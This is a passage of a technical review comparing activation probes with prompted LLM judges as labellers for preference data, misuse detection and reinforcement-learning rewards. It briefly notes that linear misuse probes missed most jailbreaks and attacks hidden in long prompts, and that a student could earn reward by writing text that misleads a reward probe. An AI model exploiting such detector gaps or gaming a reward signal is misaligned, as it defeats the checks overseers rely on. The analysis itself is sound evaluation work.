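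Larger models reverse the result on two of the datasets. Prompted Gemma 3 4B beats its own probe by 7 points on Nectar, and prompted Qwen 3 14B reaches 90% without any seed labels. On HH-RLHF, however, none of the prompted models does better than chance. This is probably partly because GPT-4 ranked the replies in Nectar and rated those in UltraFeedback, whereas people chose between the replies in HH-RLHF. A capable judge can do well on Nectar by ranking replies much as GPT-4 does, but people often disagree about which reply is better, so their choices are harder to guess from an instruction.

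The LoRA classifier beats the probe by 10 points on Nectar and loses by 1 and 5 points on the other two datasets. Galatolo and Beloucif tested the classifier only on the smallest model, so the table gives no firm reason to prefer either method. Since both need the same seed labels, a developer can try both and keep the one that does better on held-out examples.

The probe's figures also overstate how well it would judge single texts, because they measure how often it picks the better of two replies. Its accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower when it had to classify a single reply as preferred or rejected. Discarding the less confident labels improved precision only slightly.

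The case for a probe is stronger when a judge's preferences differ from those of the people it should represent. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset that records the backgrounds of the people who expressed each preference. In pretrained models, the average activations for preferred and rejected replies differed clearly. In the versions that developers had aligned to mainstream preferences, the difference shrank or disappeared.

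They then trained a probe on 500 labels from people in Africa aged 18 to 24 and used it to label the whole dataset, about 27,000 pairs. In six of eight tests, the resulting chatbots gave replies closer to the group's preferred replies than chatbots trained directly on all the group's labels did. (The paper's text gives seven, but its table shows six.) Closeness means similarity between sentence embeddings, which depends partly on style, so this is only a first indication that the group would like the replies.

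### Tolerance of wrong labels

Probe labels on HH-RLHF are wrong about 40% of the time, at least by the recorded choices, so the outcome depends on how training handles errors. Galatolo and Beloucif tried four methods, of which DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation) differ most. Both increase the probability of the preferred reply $y^+$ relative to the rejected reply $y^-$. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a reply and $\pi_0$ the probability before this training, the margin between the replies is

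$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

and the two losses are

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in these experiments, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 5 and rises on either side. The DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, from 0.47 at a margin of 5 to 0.01 at a margin of 50. A wrongly labelled pair can therefore keep pushing a DPO model towards the worse reply, though more and more weakly, while IPO limits how far any pair can move the model.

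With DPO, students trained on probe labels did worse than students trained on 50,000 true labels in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, but did better than students trained on random labels in 13. This is what one would expect if probe labels are noisy but informative. With IPO, students trained on probe labels did better than those trained on true labels in 8 of the 15 cases, and Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noise well.

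However, IPO students trained on probe labels beat those trained on random labels in only 3 of 15 cases, and lost all ten comparisons on Nectar and UltraFeedback. Random labels contain no information about preferences, so tolerance of noise can't explain why they produced better students. More likely, IPO training on informative labels damaged some of these models, and noise limited the damage. All the methods shared one learning rate, which may have been too high for IPO. On HH-RLHF, IPO with probe labels left two of the five models worse than they were before preference training. The IPO results are therefore poor evidence that probe labels can match true ones.

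A human check was inconclusive. Four people compared 250 pairs of replies across six comparisons. The tables show that the people and the automated grader disagreed about IPO on Llama 3.2 3B, although Galatolo and Beloucif say the two agreed on the direction in all six comparisons. People preferred the probe-labelled model to the one trained on true labels by 76% to 19%, while the grader preferred the model trained on true labels by 45% to 34%. The people and the grader also disagreed about the comparison with random labels. The human percentages would fit a sample of only 21 pairs, so either the people's result or the grader's could be wrong.

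Label smoothing made DPO more robust. With strong smoothing on Qwen 3 0.6B, the model trained on probe labels lost to the model trained on true labels 33% of the time, down from 63%. Its wins rose only from 17% to 25%, and the rest of the change was an increase in ties.

These students are chatbots, and a language model graded nearly all of them. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge that this is in tension with their argument that such graders have their own preferences. The DPO results are probably the better guide for a judge trained on hard labels. Like the loss such a judge would minimise, DPO's loss is a cross-entropy that rewards ever more confident answers on wrongly labelled examples.

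### Probes and judges as labellers

Several studies compare how accurately probes and judges label data, but they don't train a student on either set of labels. A more accurate labeller doesn't always produce a better student.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, kept the subject model and test sets the same. Their prompt shows two texts, asks which is better, and ends with the answer filled in, as 1 in one version and 2 in the other. They recorded the activation at that final token, subtracted averages as in Contrast-Consistent Search, and took the difference between the two versions, which cancels out what they share. Logistic regression can then predict the better text from the difference. An unsupervised probe, which needs no labels, instead uses the direction in which the differences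 vary most.

Neither the unsupervised probes nor the prompted judges had any labels, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. The test sets covered news summaries, short stories and common-sense reasoning. The probes did better in every case except one, which involved the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Maiya and colleagues corrected the prompted judges for order effects by asking each question with the options in both orders, but they read the verdict from the probabilities of "1" and "2", so the judges could not reason before answering.

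With 5,000 labelled examples, supervised probes on three sizes of Gemma 2 beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same examples. The gap was large for ratings of text quality and small for common sense. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes with enough labels, because it can fit more complex patterns. The number of labels needed evidently depends on the dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif's LoRA classifier was 10 points ahead on Nectar with 500 labels, and Chételat and colleagues found fine-tuning ahead on all six of their datasets.

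Supervision also made the probes transfer less well to other datasets. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B with one dataset and tested them on the others. On a test of choosing the ending that suits a short story, a supervised probe trained on ratings of story quality had an F1 of 0.79, while an unsupervised probe trained on the same data had 0.98. The unsupervised probe could therefore be the better labeller for a corpus unlike the seed examples, but only with a few labelled pairs to establish which end of its scale means "better".

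*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compares probes on Qwen3-32B with reward models and a prompted GPT-5.4 judge in 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. The probes chose the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or zero-shot judge. But they came first in only 43 settings, so their average depends partly on large wins in a minority of settings.

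The largest of these wins was on expert-rated creative writing, where probes reached 96% accuracy and reward models only 11% to 15%. Reversing the reward models' verdicts would have made them 85% to 89% accurate, so most of that gap comes from getting the direction of the experts' preferences wrong, which a handful of labelled examples would reveal. An optimised prompt brought the GPT-5.4 judge closer to the probes on some tasks, but the judge remained sensitive to the order of the texts and still did worse than the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks. Where annotators disagreed, no method did much better than chance. On PRISM's cross-cultural preferences, accuracy peaked at 57%.

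The evidence for probes on small models is weaker than it looks. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rate an 8B Llama model's solutions to mathematics and science problems on five qualities, such as logic and fluency. Their system, INSPECTOR, trains probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict those ratings. When the task was only to separate high from low ratings, the probes beat prompting the same model in all 60 comparisons, often by more than 20 points.

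Li and colleagues discarded most of the data to balance the ratings, leaving test sets of 17 to 142 solutions. Their fine-tuned baselines were also weak. RoBERTa, an older text encoder, had an F1 of 44% to 47% on every task, which is what a classifier would get by labeling every solution low-quality. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B matched that score on five of the 15 tasks. The probes' advantage over these baselines is therefore little evidence that probes are better than fine-tuning that works.

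Transfer between datasets was also poor. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B had F1 scores of 72% to 93% when trained and tested on the same mathematics dataset, but only 24% to 63% when trained on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested on the other. The paper calls these results comparable, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

Li and colleagues ran one test that keeps the texts, student and test problems the same for both labellers. They used either the probe or DeepSeek-V3 to rank the Llama model's solutions by quality, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the best 10%, the best 20% and so on. Students performed about equally well with either ranking, and both rankings mostly beat a random order. The labels only selected the training texts, and the student learned to solve problems rather than judge solutions. Still, the test is direct evidence that a probe can replace a judge that needs much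 more compute for sorting good training data from bad.

A good prompted judge and a good probe perform similarly at detecting misuse. Kramár and colleagues compared them on requests for help with cyberattacks, using the same weighted error they had used to set their probes' thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a fixed prompt, had an error of 2.04%. The attention probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, and a plain linear probe 6.18%. The differences between the best results are within the error bars. The probes did not beat Flash even though they were trained on thousands of examples, some labelled by security experts, while Flash had only its prompt. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the judge.

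The linear probe missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts and 70% of known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 3% and 2%. A student model trained on the linear probe's labels would learn to treat many of these attacks as harmless.

The cascade described earlier, in which Flash judged only the 8% or so of prompts on which the probe was uncertain, did better than either detector alone. For a corpus of 50,000 texts, the same rule would require about 4,000 calls to the judge. The student would then learn from the judge's labels for texts near the probe's decision boundary and from the probe's labels for the rest.

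### Probe scores as rewards

Probe scores can also train a model through reinforcement learning, which produces no fixed set of labels. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used them to reduce false factual claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. It also marked whether Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims had succeeded.
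2. Attention probes on Gemma's activations learned to reproduce these marks. One probe finds claims and another estimates whether each is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the model being trained decides whether to keep, correct or retract it, and writes several versions.
4. Two further probes score the corrections and retractions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring versions more likely.

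The probes that find and classify claims had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.88, and both reward probes had 0.88. Prasad and colleagues also checked that the probes were well calibrated, since a miscalibrated reward would train the model in the wrong direction.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the student's text, so the student can raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. Text that misleads the probe would still earn a high reward, so the effect of a flaw in the probe could grow as training continues. In practice the scores stayed useful, since choosing the best-scoring of several corrections still improved the results after training.

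Probe rewards cost much less than rewards from a prompted judge. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of the whole run of about 360 training steps at roughly $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search supplying the rewards, which makes the probes about 90 times cheaper per correction or retraction. This cost comparison doesn't show how good a student 360 steps of Gemini's rewards would have produced.

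The trained model, running together with the probes, produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The probes still flag claims as the model writes and choose the best of 32 candidate corrections each time. About 10 points of the 58 come from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text, which stops later claims from building on earlier errors, and about 12.5 come from the corrected claims themselves.

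Inserted corrections alone gave the untrained model a reduction of almost 25%. Without corrections, the trained system's overall reduction was 31%, about the same as the untrained model achieved with probes and corrections. The 10-point change in the model's own behaviour is much smaller than the headline figure, but it is the most relevant result for a student that has to work without a probe.

### Copying a judge at one remove

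The probes in *Features as Rewards* were trained on labels from Gemini, those in INSPECTOR on labels from DeepSeek-V3, and the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues on labels from GPT-4o. A student trained on labels from any of these probes indirectly copies the judge that labeled the probe's training data, along with the probe's own mistakes.

Suppose a judge is right about 85% of texts and a probe agrees with the judge on 90%. If the probe's disagreements are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, the probe's accuracy is

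$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

The probe's accuracy could be as low as 75%, if it disagrees with the judge only where the judge is right, or as high as 95%, if it disagrees only where the judge is wrong. A test against the judge's labels would give 90% in either case. The high figure is possible in principle because a linear probe can't reproduce every inconsistency in the judge's verdicts and may average some of them out. The judge's consistent mistakes are likely to carry over to the probe and the student.

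Cost is the most common reason to accept this. If the judge costs one unit per text and the probe costs a ninetieth of that, labelling 50,000 texts with the judge costs 50,000 units. Having the judge label 1,000 seed texts and the probe label the corpus costs about 1,560. But the factor of 90 comes from a judge that searched the web to check claims. A judge that returns a single token needs about as much computation as a subject model of the same size needs to produce the activations. Maiya and colleagues' probes and prompted judges both needed two passes through the model per comparison, so a developer in that position would save no computation by adding a probe.

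This circularity doesn't arise when the seed labels come from another source, such as an answer key, human judgments or an experimenter's instructions to lie. The probe can then learn a distinction that a prompted judge gets wrong.

A probe may also help when a prompted judge can't tell from the text whether the property is present, but only if the student can learn to do so. This is possible when the text contains clues that nobody has managed to describe in a prompt.

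A developer can find out whether a probe improves on the judge that trained it without labelling a large test set. For a yes-or-no property, the two have the same accuracy wherever they agree, so only their disagreements matter. If they disagree on a share $d$ of texts, and the probe is right in a share $r$ of those disagreements, then

$$\text{accuracy of probe} - \text{accuracy of judge} = d\,(2r - 1)$$

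With $d = 0.10$ and $r = 0.6$, the probe is 2 percentage points more accurate. People would need to check perhaps 200 randomly chosen disagreements, without seeing which labeller gave each verdict, to estimate $r$ to within about 7 percentage points and the difference in accuracy to within about 1.4. The same check can compare the student with the judge, and that comparison also includes whatever the student lost or gained in learning from the probe.
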